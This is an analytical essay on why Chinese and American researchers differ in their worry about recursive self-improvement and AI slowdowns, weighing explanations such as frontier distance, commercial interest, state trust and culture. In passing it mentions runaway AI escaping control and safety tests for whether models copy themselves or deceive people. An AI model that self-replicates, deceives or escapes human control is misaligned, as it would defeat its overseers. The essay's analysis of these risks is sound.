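Eric Xu of Huawei suggests that developers in China haven't yet reached the level at which they would feel the risks that Americans report. Qian, quoted in *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026), similarly says that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet Kuai Keji presents Xu's view as a firm prediction that developers in China will naturally reach the same judgment as American ones once their models are advanced enough. He is more tentative in the English quotations in The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, repeatedly saying "maybe".

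If Xu is right, concern in China should grow as models improve, and the people closest to the strongest models should be the most worried. Some evidence fits this prediction. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3, and Yao Shunyu of Tencent warned about cyber harm. Field's interviewees at frontier companies also took RSI more seriously than academics did, and some said this was because they had watched progress from the inside.

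But Americans were worried when their own models were weaker than the best Chinese models are today. Field's interviews took place months before the release of the American systems that GLM-5.3 now roughly matches at hacking. If strong models were enough to cause alarm, researchers at Chinese laboratories should already be at least as worried as Field's interviewees were, and perhaps they are in private. Huang and Gao Wen published their warning before ChatGPT existed, so they didn't need a powerful model to become concerned.

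Huawei's commercial interest in faster development may be smaller than it looks, because more orders wouldn't immediately increase its sales. Xu said separately that the company couldn't make enough AI computing equipment to meet domestic demand.

### Is it their commercial position?

Developers who are behind have more to lose from a slowdown, and those who rely on free downloads to find customers have more to lose from limits on open release. This explanation fits the public arguments well. Hall, Pan and Baptista report in *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques* that researchers and state media in China have argued that a slowdown could preserve the American lead. American companies are also divided over open weights largely according to what they sell.

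Commercial position does not seem to fully explain these views, because some people without a product to sell also oppose a slowdown. Gao Wen, who directs a state-backed laboratory, and Gong Ke, who heads a policy institute, both rejected the American calls. They may have been defending China's position rather than a company's, which would not be a purely commercial motive. Coxon's departure from Anthropic is also hard to explain by his employer's interests.

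Commercial position also does not explain why Americans would expect RSI sooner. Investors reward the promise of a self-improving system in both countries, and Z.ai is raising money partly to build one. Skeptics in Field's study suspected American companies of exaggerating to attract investors. Commercial position therefore explains people's views on government policy better than their forecasts about AI.

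### Do they trust the state to stop a runaway AI?

According to Minval's summary of the New York Times report, experts and officials in China find it hard to believe that AI could overpower the state. One woman, unnamed in the summary, says the authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity or take away people's phones, so it is difficult to persuade the Communist Party that something living in a computer is a threat.

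If this explanation is right, researchers in China will worry less about losing control of AI than about people misusing it, even as models improve. They will also feel less secure about AI that runs abroad, where Beijing can't cut the power. Tse offers some support for the general idea, mentioning a survey in which the Chinese public thought AGI could be an existential risk but still wanted to develop it because they considered the risks largely controllable. Researchers know more than the public about how AI systems fail, however, so the survey may not reflect their views.

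The main evidence against this explanation is that the state has become less confident, as version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework shows. Also, cutting the power works only if someone notices the problem in time and knows which computers to switch off. Hugging Face, for example, didn't know at first who had attacked it.

Trust in the state may also make researchers more comfortable with regulation. Tse thinks public trust helps explain why China is more willing than the United States to consider binding rules. Someone who expects the government to intervene when necessary might see less need for companies to agree among themselves to slow down.

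### Is the difference cultural?

Liang Fang, who leads AI safety work at Concordia AI, told the New York Times that Chinese culture emphasizes the unity of heaven and humanity and regards everything, including AI, as part of nature. In Minval's summary, people in China therefore tend to see technology as a companion rather than a destructive force. The newspaper contrasts this with the Western story of Frankenstein, in which a creature turns on its maker.

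The evidence does not fit well with a deep cultural divide between China and the West. Such a divide should change slowly, but China's official wording on loss of control changed substantially between 2024 and 2026. Researchers in Britain and Germany should also be about as alarmed as those in California, but the Europeans in Field's study reported skepticism similar to China's. Zhang Bo and Huang Tiejun grew up in China, yet they have warned for years about machines escaping human control.

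The culture of particular workplaces is a better explanation. Field's interviewees at frontier companies said their leaders encouraged discussion of RSI. One interviewee said that raising the subject at universities could make people think you were "a bit of a crackpot", and another suggested you might lose your funding. People who believe in RSI also tend to leave universities for the companies. Chan says worrying about superhuman AI isn't part of Chinese tech culture. That may be true even if ancient philosophy has nothing to do with it. Such worry isn't part of the culture at many American universities and European laboratories either.

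### Is the debate only quieter?

Kevin Xu, who runs a technology hedge fund in the United States, told AFP that China and the United States have "more similarities than differences" on AI safety. According to Gulf News, he added that people in China don't fight over these issues in public or make them go viral. If he is right, the two countries should look more alike in private conversations and technical papers than in speeches and social media posts.

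Technical papers from China resemble those written elsewhere. The survey of RSI failures by Pu and colleagues at Renmin University, for example, could have come from an American laboratory. Tse said in 2025 that Concordia AI had counted about 31 groups in China that had each published several papers on AI safety. Sheehan and Zhuang heard more interest in pacing in private than they found in the press. Tse describes technology and policy circles in China as closely connected, which might discourage researchers from contradicting officials.

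Public caution probably hides some concern in China, but anonymous accounts suggest that at least part of the difference is real. The engineers who spoke to Mint could have admitted to hidden fears without their employers finding out, and the professor in Field's study described skepticism among ordinary Weibo users, not just silence.

Of the five explanations for the difference, distance from the frontier and commercial position have the most support. Distance from the frontier helps explain how near RSI seems to researchers, and commercial position helps explain why people oppose a slowdown. Debate is quieter in China, which makes the difference look larger than it is. The evidence that trust in the state plays a role is mixed, and the claim about national culture has the least support.

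### Do experts in both countries agree on the risks?

Brian Tse says that experts in China and the United States largely agree on what the risks are, but describe and rank them differently. The first half of his claim is well supported for specialists in AI safety. The framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. In the accompanying tests, the researchers looked at whether models could copy themselves, deceive people or carry out uncontrolled AI research. The host of The Cognitive Revolution said he couldn't have told where the framework came from without the names on it.

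That similarity is not independent confirmation, however. Tse says he and his co-authors drew on international best practice, and researchers in the two countries have attended the same conferences and read the same papers for years. Tse also organizes meetings between them, so the experts he knows best were already interested in the shared risks and are not a random sample of people who build models in either country.

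The second half of the claim is harder to test because many statements about China's priorities come from officials. In *AI armageddon looks different from China*, Thorbecke describes a September essay by State Security Minister Chen Yixin that puts threats to social stability first and cyber threats second, and doesn't mention extinction. This fits Tse's account of different rankings, but Chen is responsible for state security, so he would naturally start with those threats. Sun Chenghao, a scholar of international security at Tsinghua, told AFP that the two countries were "developing a more realistic and shared understanding" of the risks, which suggests they don't fully share one yet.

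Researchers disagree about how to rank the dangers even when they aren't grouped by country. In the Cybernews poll, the most common choice got votes from fewer than four in ten respondents. Tse's claim is therefore most convincing as a statement about which risks belong on the list. Two experts who accept the same list could still have good reason to disagree about whether to slow down now if one expects self-improving AI next year and the other expects it in 25 years.
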